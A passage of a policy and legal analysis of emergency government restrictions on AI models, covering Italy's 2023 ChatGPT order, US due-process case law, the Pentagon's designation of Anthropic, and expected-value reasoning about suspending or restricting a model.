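This protection takes time. Before Florida filed the motion, the two sides disputed which court should hear the lawsuit. In July the state called OpenAI's arguments for moving it to federal court "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in a ruling reported on 14 September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late October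 a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times described the motion but mentioned no ruling on it, and none was publicly known a month later. Courts can move faster, and Florida's rules allow an injunction without notice to the other side if the harm would otherwise occur before that side could be heard. A judge is more likely to grant such an injunction against a particular release than against all future development of a company's models.

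### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT without needing a court order. It ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

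The Garante relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an authority temporarily limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure, and the board confirmed it afterwards. OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it would do and faced a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover if it didn't comply. It blocked users in Italy within about a day.

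On 11 April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, which the Commerce Department didn't do when it restricted Anthropic. The conditions included clearer information for users, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them for ChatGPT to return on 28 April, with later deadlines for the rest. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The company called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

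The block was easy to get around. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. They also found signs that more people were using tools that hide a user's location. A national restriction may therefore do little against a determined attacker, who has more reason than a programmer to evade it.

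A European authority would now find it harder to repeat Italy's order against OpenAI. In 2023 the company had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act on its own. It has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which puts Ireland's authority in charge of most cases. Other national authorities can still act alone in exceptional circumstances, but only within their own countries and for at most three months.

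Privacy law is also of little use against the most serious dangers. A model could explain how to make a nerve agent without misusing anyone's personal data. An authority could perhaps find a privacy problem with almost any large chatbot and use it as a pretext to restrict it, but the developer could then get the restriction lifted by fixing its privacy notice, without making the model any safer.

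### Restriction by request

The US government's main framework for frontier models has no compulsory step. As Just Security noted, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provided only for voluntary reviews before release, and in it he took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on American AI developers. Under this framework, the government can test a model and object to it, but needs another power, such as export controls, to stop its release.

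Before launching GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI showed the government what the models could do and shared the names of the partners who would get them first. Officials had requested this limited release, which OpenAI called a "short-term step" and the best path to a wider release within weeks. It said it would meanwhile work with the administration on the framework under the executive order and on a "repeatable process" for future releases.

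A request like this has several advantages. Officials don't have to prove that using a model is an export, and the developer can suggest a narrower limit that addresses the same concern. OpenAI's partners could use the new models from the start, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 altogether. A request also avoids a public accusation, which matters if the report turns out to be false. Either side can end the arrangement in a day, without waiting for a court or a new licence decision.

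It is less clear how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was. The company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI didn't publicly give this as its reason, and it may have wanted a cautious launch anyway. But even without a threat from officials, it would have known that refusing might have consequences. Kessler made that connection fairly openly in a July warning to companies outside the voluntary process.

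The public learned that the government had asked for a limited release, but not which capability worried officials, what evidence they had, or what OpenAI would have to show for the limit to end. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials prevented a serious attack or delayed a harmless product, or whether a competitor with a similar model got the same treatment.

A developer that agrees to a government's request has no decision to appeal and little wish to sue a government whose goodwill it needs, but its customers may be more willing to sue. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The main distributor stopped selling the books, but four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held that this informal censorship was unconstitutional. In *NRA v.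 Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress someone's speech but may not coerce them into doing so.

These cases would help an AI customer only if a court treated access to a model as protected speech, which is unsettled. The customer would also have to show that the government caused the restriction. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users failed to show this because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. An AI developer nearly always has its own safety reasons for limiting a model, so many claims would probably fail for the same reason.

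The government could fix the worst of these problems without slowing requests much. Within a few days of a request, it could publish the name of the model, the general kind of danger and the date the limit will end unless officials renew it. It could keep the jailbreak secret. If a developer refuses and officials still think the danger is serious, they should have to use a formal power and meet its standard of proof.

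## Legal tests of proportionality and fair procedure

Even when a regulator has the power to restrict a model, courts can review how it used that power. In the EU, a court can check whether the restriction was proportionate. American courts mostly check whether the statute allowed the agency to act on the evidence it had, and whether the company got fair notice and a hearing. They have no general proportionality test for restrictions on business.

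### The EU's proportionality test

The EU test has three parts:

- A measure is suitable if it can help achieve a legitimate aim.
- It is necessary if no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well.
- It is not excessive if the harm it causes is in proportion to the aim.

Suppose the AI Office wants to stop Heron, the hypothetical model, from helping anyone make a nerve agent. Switching off Heron's image generator would be unsuitable, because images have nothing to do with the danger. Withdrawing Heron would be suitable, but unnecessary if its developer could reliably limit chemistry answers to vetted laboratories. Even if no narrower limit worked, withdrawal could be excessive if Heron added almost nothing to what a chemist can find in a library.

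Most disputes are about necessity, because the developer can usually name a milder measure and the regulator can usually say that it might fail. When a decision depends on complex technical judgements, EU judges overturn it only if the measure was manifestly inappropriate or the authority made an obvious error, although they also check that the authority looked carefully at the relevant facts. A developer therefore needs to show more than that a milder measure, such as a filter, might have worked.

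### Acting on unsettled science

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld an EU ban on certain antibiotics in animal feed, including Pfizer's virginiamycin, which farmers used in small doses to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had reviewed Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned the drug in December 1998.

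Pfizer objected that nobody had proved the danger. The judges replied that the EU can act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real. But they ruled out bans based on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", as quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law. The scientific data available when the EU acts must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they don't fully demonstrate it.

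The Council could depart from its committee's conclusion only by giving reasons of at least equal scientific weight. The judges thought it had done so, partly because it relied on other passages in the committee's report. According to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme, they rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including its complaint about the reasons for the ban. Critics of the judgment say it let politicians overrule the scientists they had consulted.

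The European Commission set out conditions for precautionary measures in a 2000 communication. A measure should be proportionate to the level of protection the authority has chosen, be consistent with similar measures it has already taken, and treat comparable cases alike. The authority should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measure as evidence arrives, and say who must produce that evidence.

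The communication allows a measure to last as long as the evidence remains incomplete and the risk is too high to accept, and doesn't require a fixed end date. This standard works poorly for frontier models because evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability may never be complete. The antibiotic ban was provisional, but the EU never lifted it, and since 2006 EU law has prohibited the use of all antibiotics as growth promoters.

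Applied to AI, *Pfizer* would rule out a restriction based on an anonymous post that contains nothing regulators can check. It should also rule out a restriction based only on the fact that nobody can know everything a capable model might do, since that is true of every capable model. An engineer's dated summary of a synthesis route, with matching logs, is much closer to the kind of evidence the court accepted.

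The comparison is limited because scientists had studied antibiotic resistance for decades before the ban, while an AI regulator may have a few days. In a companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance held that the EU could act without an opinion from its scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity. A court might similarly expect the AI Office to consult its scientific panel or explain why it had no time.

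Alpharma also complained that it had not been heard before the ban. The judges held that companies have no general right to a hearing before the EU adopts a general law. But an order against a single AI developer would be an individual decision, so the developer would normally have a right to be heard under EU law.

### American limits on acting before proof

American courts have reached similar conclusions by interpreting particular statutes. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), manufacturers of lead additives challenged a rule that cut the amount of lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm from the lead in exhaust fumes.

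The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed by five votes to four. It held that something can endanger people before it has harmed anyone. The court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" when the evidence was uncertain because it was at the limits of current knowledge. The agency could act on a less likely harm if it would be more serious, but it couldn't act on a hunch.

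The Supreme Court took a stricter view of a different statute in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, and the agency assumed that no dose was safe. Four justices held in the lead opinion that the agency first had to find that existing levels posed a significant risk. They wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, for example, would clearly not be significant, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be.

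They did not require anything close to scientific certainty, and let the agency make cautious assumptions when estimating the risk. The two cases therefore conflict less than they first appear to. An agency can act before it has proof, but it has to explain why the danger is large enough to matter. For a jailbreak, that would mean estimating how much it adds to what attackers can already do.

Neither case governs the June order against Fable 5. The order was legally based on an "unacceptable risk" of military intelligence use, and Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts normally use to check whether an agency's evidence supports its decision. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and the exemption makes the constitutional right to a fair procedure more important.

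### When a hearing can wait

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". The government must usually give the person notice and a chance to respond first, but courts allow exceptions in emergencies.

The classic exception is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors told a warehouse company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone rotten. The company refused, and the city stopped all deliveries to and from its warehouse. The company argued that the city had to hold a hearing before seizing or destroying the food, and that there was no urgency because the poultry could stay in cold storage during the dispute.

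The Supreme Court ruled for the city, allowing it to postpone the hearing but not to refuse one. Someone might sell rotten food while a hearing went on, and the legislature was entitled to remove that risk. The owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the poultry turned out to be sound, and the inspectors' opinion wouldn't bind the court hearing that case.

As with the poultry, an AI model could cause harm while lawyers prepare. Suspending the model is easier to undo than destroying food. But an inspector can tell fairly quickly whether a chicken is rotten, while a jailbreak report may take days to test. The less reliable the first judgement, the more the company needs a prompt chance to correct it.

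The modern test of fair procedure comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical file, and he argued that he should have had an oral hearing first. The US Supreme Court weighed three things: the importance of what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far a better procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government. It held that written exchanges beforehand and a full hearing afterwards were enough.

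Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Barry v. Barchi* that the later hearing must come quickly. New York's racing authority had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days because his horse tested positive for a drug. The Court allowed the authority to suspend him based on the test alone. But state law did not guarantee a quick hearing, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on his objections, and the Court held that this violated his rights. Anthropic's models were under a similar restriction for 18 days.

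Secret evidence doesn't remove these rights entirely. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), an appeals court accepted that the government could freeze a charity's assets without warning, because the charity might otherwise move the money. But it held that officials should have told the charity more about the reasons for the freeze. They could have written an unclassified summary or shown the secret material to a lawyer with a security clearance.

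### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

Courts applied these rules to Anthropic in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The main risk described in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector explained in uncontradicted written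 declarations that the company can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then dropped the claim.

A hearing would have caught this mistake. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. Lin held that, without a real emergency, the Pentagon should have notified the company, disclosed the unclassified material and let it reply in writing. The government couldn't plausibly claim that secrecy prevented this, because it later filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

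Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment prohibits. Days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Just after the designation, the Pentagon was still seeking a contract with the company and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Both actions are hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic would sabotage its software.

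The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The majority said the statute depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because she had applied a different law.

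Somewhat like the EU's necessity test, this second statute requires the Pentagon to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority wasn't persuaded. It also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

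Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Both rulings are in force. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in covered defence work, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and let him skip the notice that Congress required, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a post on the AI news blog Bot Mutiny.

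The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was publicly known by late November.

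### A checklist for an urgent order

These cases suggest six things that an urgent order against a model should include or lead to. The deadlines in the table are suggestions, and no court has set them.

| Requirement | Reason for it | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The developer can't answer an accusation it doesn't understand, and a court can't review one | With the order |
| The evidence, or a summary without the secrets | The developer may spot a factual mistake, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon case | 24 hours |
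| A hearing before someone who didn't sign the order | An emergency justifies a late hearing, not the lack of one | 7 days |
| An expiry date | Officials may otherwise leave a provisional measure in place indefinitely | 7 days on reason to suspect; 14 days, renewable, on reasonable grounds |
| Conditions for lifting the order | A restriction is no longer necessary once the developer has removed the danger | 3 days |
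| Like treatment of like models | Restricting one of several equally dangerous models does little for safety and invites favouritism | A first comparison within 7 days |

The order against Fable 5 did badly on most of these points, though the government has a reasonable defence on some of them.

The first issue is the reasons the government gave. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named the legal provisions and the danger, but not his evidence for the danger. The government can reply that a letter written in an afternoon need not be as thorough as a court judgment, and that Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak. That reply is fair for the jailbreak but weak if suspected Chinese access to Mythos was also a reason, since Anthropic says that officials never raised it in those conversations.

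The public learned of the order from Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised this secrecy and argued that people need to know the rules that bind them. "Is informed" letters are usually private, as Just Security noted, and a detailed explanation could have helped attackers copy the jailbreak. But a paragraph describing the general danger would have revealed little that Anthropic hadn't already published that evening.

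The government has a stronger case on disclosure of evidence than its critics acknowledge, because Anthropic already had the most important document, Amazon's findings, before the order arrived. Anthropic seems to have lacked the National Security Agency's view of how far an attacker could take the technique, which may well have been classified. Anthropic could still have learned from a short unclassified summary whether the agency had tested the jailbreak or only read about it, and directed its reply accordingly.

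The government can also argue that Anthropic was heard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to senior officials on three calls before the letter, and company staff met officials in person three days after it. *Mathews* doesn't require a trial, and the calls gave Anthropic more chance to respond beforehand than the Chicago warehouse had. The government could add that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, as the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about tea imports. This argument is weaker here because the order also covered foreign staff in the company's American offices.

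The main defect was that Anthropic had no quick way to reach an independent decision-maker and had to persuade the same officials who had imposed the order. A company can normally appeal an export control decision to the under secretary who runs the bureau, but the regulations set no firm deadline for an answer, and he is not a neutral judge of the bureau's work.

The letter had no known expiry date. Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, faster than most courts would have acted. The government could have renewed a fixed-term order if the danger remained, which answers its possible objection that an expiry date would have let Anthropic wait instead of repairing the model. Under the checklist, a 14-day order would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick made his first concession. He would have had to give reasons for renewing it to keep Fable 5 offline for the remaining four days.

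The lack of clear conditions for lifting the order is harder to defend. David Sacks had said publicly that a fix for the jailbreak would be enough, but officials in the talks reportedly asked for far more. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by publishing the steps needed to remove the threat. A developer that doesn't know what will satisfy the regulator can't tell whether to spend its time on repairs, testing or legal advice.

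### Like treatment of like models

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, pointed out that the government took no action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 even though the same technique reportedly worked on it. Cato similarly argued that if advanced hacking ability was the reason for the order, other developers whose models have that ability should have received letters too.

The government's best answer is that the models weren't alike. An administration official said that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the same jailbreak is more serious on a more capable model, so the concern was the capabilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, not the minor flaws that Amazon's researchers had found. Two weeks later, when OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, officials asked for limits on that release too.

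A difference in capability would be a legitimate reason to treat the models differently, but the government would need to show that the jailbreak could reach abilities that GPT-5.5 lacks, and it has published no such result. It also asked OpenAI to limit a release but ordered Anthropic to do so. Outsiders can't tell whether this was because OpenAI was willing to agree or because Anthropic's model was already on sale, which made the matter more urgent.

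A developer would struggle to win in an American court by arguing only that it was treated unequally. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court confirmed that a single person can claim unequal treatment, but only if the government has no rational basis for the difference. Mythos's reputation for hacking would probably count as a rational basis. The EU standard is somewhat stricter, because the authority needs objective grounds for treating comparable cases differently.

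### Was the order retaliation?

Lin's ruling makes the charge of retaliation more credible than it was in June. By August, the judge had found that the President and the Defense Secretary had punished Anthropic for its views only months before the Commerce Department acted. Amazon's report would have been a convenient justification for any officials who wanted to hurt the company again.

But the ruling doesn't show that they did. It concerned different actions by a different department. In June, officials had a specific report from one of Anthropic's own investors, and several other companies had reportedly contacted them as well. They restored the model in less than three weeks, which would be odd if they wanted to cripple the company. In the Pentagon case, by contrast, officials had openly connected the punishment to what Anthropic said.

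American courts test such mixed motives under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). The person claiming retaliation must first show that protected speech was a substantial factor in the government's decision. The government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without that speech. To defend the June order this way, it would have to prove that it would have ordered a company that had criticized it less to withdraw a model with the same abilities and the same jailbreak.

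No court has ruled on that question. The best evidence would be the emails and notes from 11 and 12 June, along with any test of a rival's model. The charge would be much stronger if officials had chosen the measure before hearing from Amazon or had refused to look at comparable models. From the public evidence, a real security concern seems more likely to have been the main cause, though hostility towards Anthropic may have made officials quicker to choose a severe measure. A prompt comparison with other models would have protected both the government and the developer.

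### Could procedure make emergency action impossible?

People who worry about missed dangers raise the serious objection that every requirement gives a developer's lawyers something to challenge. The lawyers can argue that the reasons were too vague, the summary left out too much or the chosen comparison was unfair, and a judge who agrees may allow a dangerous model back online. Officials who expect this will delay until their file is perfect, which will be too late if the danger is stolen weights or a jailbreak spreading online.

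OSHA's history gives this worry some support. Between 1981 and 2010, the agency took more than seven years on average to issue a new safety standard, according to a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. One of several reasons was that OSHA had to meet the test in the Benzene case. OSHA can also issue emergency standards immediately when workers face grave danger. But an appeals court struck down its emergency standard on asbestos in 1984, and the agency didn't issue another until 2021, during the pandemic.

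Judges may also lack the knowledge to question a security decision. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A similar comparison will favour the government in almost any AI emergency, because the court will be weighing the developer's financial losses against possible deaths.

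The checklist avoids much of the delay by requiring only a page of reasons before a regulator acts. The regulator could write that page in the time officials spent on the phone to Anthropic on 12 June. The other steps come afterwards, while the model is offline. A challenge shouldn't automatically suspend the order, and the first reviewer could be a judge or official with a security clearance and a technical adviser. Lin's ruling is compatible with this approach, since she accepted that the government can act first in a genuine emergency.

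Giving the developer a summary of the evidence and a hearing still has two drawbacks. The work may fall to the same few experts who should be testing the model, which is a real problem for an office as small as CAISI. And sometimes the decisive evidence will be an intercepted message that officials can't even summarise without exposing the source, so the developer can't answer it properly, however good the procedure is. In that case, a reviewer with security clearance should see the original, and the government should have to find other evidence before it renews the order more than once or twice.

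## Weighing action taken too soon against action taken too late

A regulator that has to defend a restriction as proportionate must compare its cost, which is fairly certain, with a harm that may never happen. The usual method is to compare expected losses. Let $p$ be the probability that the report is true, $h$ the chance that a real danger causes harm before anyone establishes the facts, $L$ the loss if it does, $s$ the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and $c$ the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking when

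$$p \times h \times L \times s > c.$$

If several measures pass, the regulator should take the one with the largest gap between the two sides.

### Suspension or a narrower restriction

Suppose someone reports that Heron, the invented model, can break into payment systems. The figures here are also invented. A successful attack would cost €10 billion. If the report is true, there is a 10% chance of an attack in the two weeks needed to establish the facts, so the expected loss over that period is €1 billion.

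The regulator could suspend Heron for those two weeks, which would cost €200 million and prevent all of the harm. Or it could limit Heron's answers about hacking to vetted security firms, which would cost €10 million and prevent 40% of the harm. In millions of euros, the restriction beats doing nothing when $400p > 10$, which means a probability above 2.5%. The suspension beats the restriction when

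$$1000p - 200 > 400p - 10,$$

which means a probability above about 32%.

The table gives the expected benefit minus the cost, in millions of euros, for the three probabilities from the earlier testing example: 5% before the test, 40% after a positive result and 0.6% after a negative one.

| Probability that the report is true | Do nothing | Restriction | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0 | −7.6 | −194 |
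| 5% | 0 | +10 | −150 |
| 40% | 0 | +150 | +200 |

So the regulator should take no action on Heron at a probability of 0.6%, restrict it at 5% and suspend it at 40%. If the regulator had only compared suspension with doing nothing, it would have suspended Heron at any probability above 20%. Between 20% and 32% that would be a mistake, because the extra protection from suspending Heron rather than restricting it isn't worth the extra €190 million.

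If a regulator suspends models over reports that are 40% likely to be true, most of its suspensions will turn out to be false alarms, even if suspending was the right decision every time.

The share of harm that a suspension would prevent matters as much as whether the report is true. If attackers could switch to other models and still do 80% of the damage, suspending Heron would prevent only 20% of it. At 40% probability, the expected benefit is €80 million, much less than the suspension costs. This is why it mattered that officials apparently did not test Amazon's finding on weaker models before they acted against Fable 5.

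### When to test first

A test is worth paying for if its result could change the decision. At 5%, the regulator would restrict Heron without a test, for an expected net benefit of €10 million. With the test from the earlier example, it would suspend Heron after a positive result and do nothing after a negative one. The expected net benefit is then

$$0.05 \times 0.9 \times 1000 - 0.1115 \times 200 \approx 22.7,$$

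where 0.1115 is the overall chance of a positive result. An instant test would therefore be worth up to about €12.7 million. Even a perfect one would be worth only €30 million.

Sometimes the same test is worth nothing because neither result would change the regulator's decision. If the regulator starts with a probability of 0.1%, a positive result raises it to only about 1.3%, which is still too low for the restriction. If the regulator starts at 90%, a negative result lowers the probability to about 49%, which is still high enough for a suspension.

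Real tests take time, and harm can occur while they run. Suppose the regulator has reached 40% and can order a second test that takes a week. The second test is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent. Suppose also that an attack is equally likely on any day and that the burden of each measure grows at a constant rate. The regulator has four main options.

| First week | Second week | Expected net benefit |
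|---|---|---|
| Suspend Heron without testing | Keep it suspended | €200 million |
| Test Heron and leave it unrestricted | Follow the result | €145 million |
| Test Heron and restrict it | Follow the result | €220 million |
| Test Heron and suspend it | Follow the result | €245 million |

A regulator that follows the result would suspend Heron if the test is positive and restrict it if the test is negative, because the probability is still about 7% after a negative result.

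The test is worth about €45 million if Heron is offline during the test. If Heron stays unrestricted during the test, waiting for the result is worse than suspending Heron without a test. Waiting would be better only if the test took less than about four days.

Regulators can therefore usually act while they find out more, unless the law makes them choose. If the European Commission had to evaluate a model before taking any measure, as it must before ordering mitigation, its only option would be the worst one in the table.

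### What nobody can undo

These calculations assume that the regulator can reverse its decision after two weeks. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the loss of future options counts against an irreversible step, such as building on wild land, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. The OECD points out that this argument also requires a chance to learn something during the delay, because without new information nobody will have a reason to use the option that waiting preserves.

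Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case. Suppose Northmoor, Heron's developer, wants to publish them, which would bring society €60 million of benefits in the first month and €300 million afterwards. There is a 20% chance that the weights would let criminals do €1 billion of damage. Publishing now has an expected value of $360 - 200 = 160$ million euros, so it looks worthwhile. Publishing a month later without learning anything has an expected value of only €100 million.

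But suppose a month of testing would settle whether the danger is real. Northmoor would then publish only if Heron was safe, for an expected value of $0.8 \times 300 = 240$ million euros. Learning raises the value of waiting from €100 million to €240 million. Economists call this €140 million difference the quasi-option value. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes it as the value of learning conditional on preservation. Here it is large enough to make waiting the better choice, although publishing now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

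The argument for delay is much weaker if someone else has already published an equally capable model, because a delay would then prevent little harm. It also doesn't justify waiting indefinitely. If the first month of tests is inconclusive, the regulator has to ask what another month would reveal.

A model on the developer's own servers is easier to withdraw, as the Fable 5 order showed. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it, such as stealing data with an exploit it wrote. Withdrawal may also become harder over time. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), Renaud Lambiotte models people who lose skills as they rely on AI and tend to copy more successful peers. In Lambiotte's model, temporarily low prices can leave a population dependent on AI even after prices rise again. The result is theoretical, but it gives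 regulators a reason to act on a serious report before millions of people depend on the AI model.

A suspension can also have permanent effects. A start-up that loses its main tool may close, and a hospital may be hacked through a flaw that the model would have found. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes. He distinguishes two more useful meanings, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. In terms of flexibility, publishing weights is clearly harder to undo than a suspension, because the regulator can lift a suspension and stop further losses. The difference is smaller for a hosted model and depends on how much damage an attacker could do before the developer cut off access.

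In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that expecting to know more soon is often not a reason for a regulator to be more cautious. They compared two societies that face the same risk from using a possibly toxic product, where the damage depends on total use over time. Only one of the societies expects scientists to learn more about the risk.

That society has a reason to use more of the product now. It can "learn then act", cutting back later if the news is bad, which makes it better off on average and less worried about the future. It also has a reason to use less now. Because its later choices will depend on the news, its future is less predictable, and a prudent society prepares for that. If $v$ is the benefit people get from consumption, the second reason wins in the cases the economists could solve only when

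$$-\frac{v'''}{v''} \ge 2 \times \left(-\frac{v''}{v'}\right).$$

The left side of the condition measures prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is riskier, and the fraction in brackets measures risk aversion. With the most common form of utility function, the condition holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Published estimates of that coefficient range from 0.1 to 100.

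In Gollier and colleagues' simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, the prospect of better information cut early use of the substance from 10 units to 4. Early use fell below 2 units when society also could not remove the substance faster than it decayed naturally. With a coefficient of 2, the prospect of better information increased early use unless society faced the same limit on removal. Irreversibility is a more reliable reason for caution than the prospect of better information, although Gollier and colleagues cite a climate model in which irreversibility can favor less caution.

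Expecting to know more in two weeks is a poor reason, on its own, to suspend a model today. A regulator also needs to show that serious harm could happen within those two weeks, or that nobody could reverse what happens during that time.

### The argument for precaution

People who want regulators to act before they have proof can argue in five steps:

1. If the report is true, the harm could be severe and nobody could reverse it.
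2. It could happen before anyone establishes whether the report is true.
3. The proposed measure would prevent a substantial part of it.
4. The measure itself would do much less damage, even if the report turned out to be false.
5. When all of this holds, a lack of proof is not a good reason to wait.

The last step resembles the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution, accepts such weak versions of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls them truisms, but useful when companies demand certainty before accepting any regulation.

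He attacks a stronger version, which calls for strict regulation of any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that this principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water might have saved between 5 and about 110 lives a year, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some water suppliers and leave people drinking from private wells with even more arsenic.

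Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. An attack carried out with a jailbroken model would make the news, and everyone would know which model was used. If regulators suspend that model and a hospital is hacked because its security team lost access to it, probably nobody will connect the attack to the suspension.

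The security leaders who asked the government to reverse the Fable 5 order were worried about this kind of harm. It counts as a cost in the rule, and it occurs whether or not the report is true. Suppose that suspending Heron would lead to €150 million in damage from attacks that defenders would otherwise have stopped, while restricting it would lead to none because vetted defenders would keep their access. Suspension is then better than restriction only if the probability that the report is true is above about 57%, instead of 32%. At 40%, the regulator should now choose the restriction.

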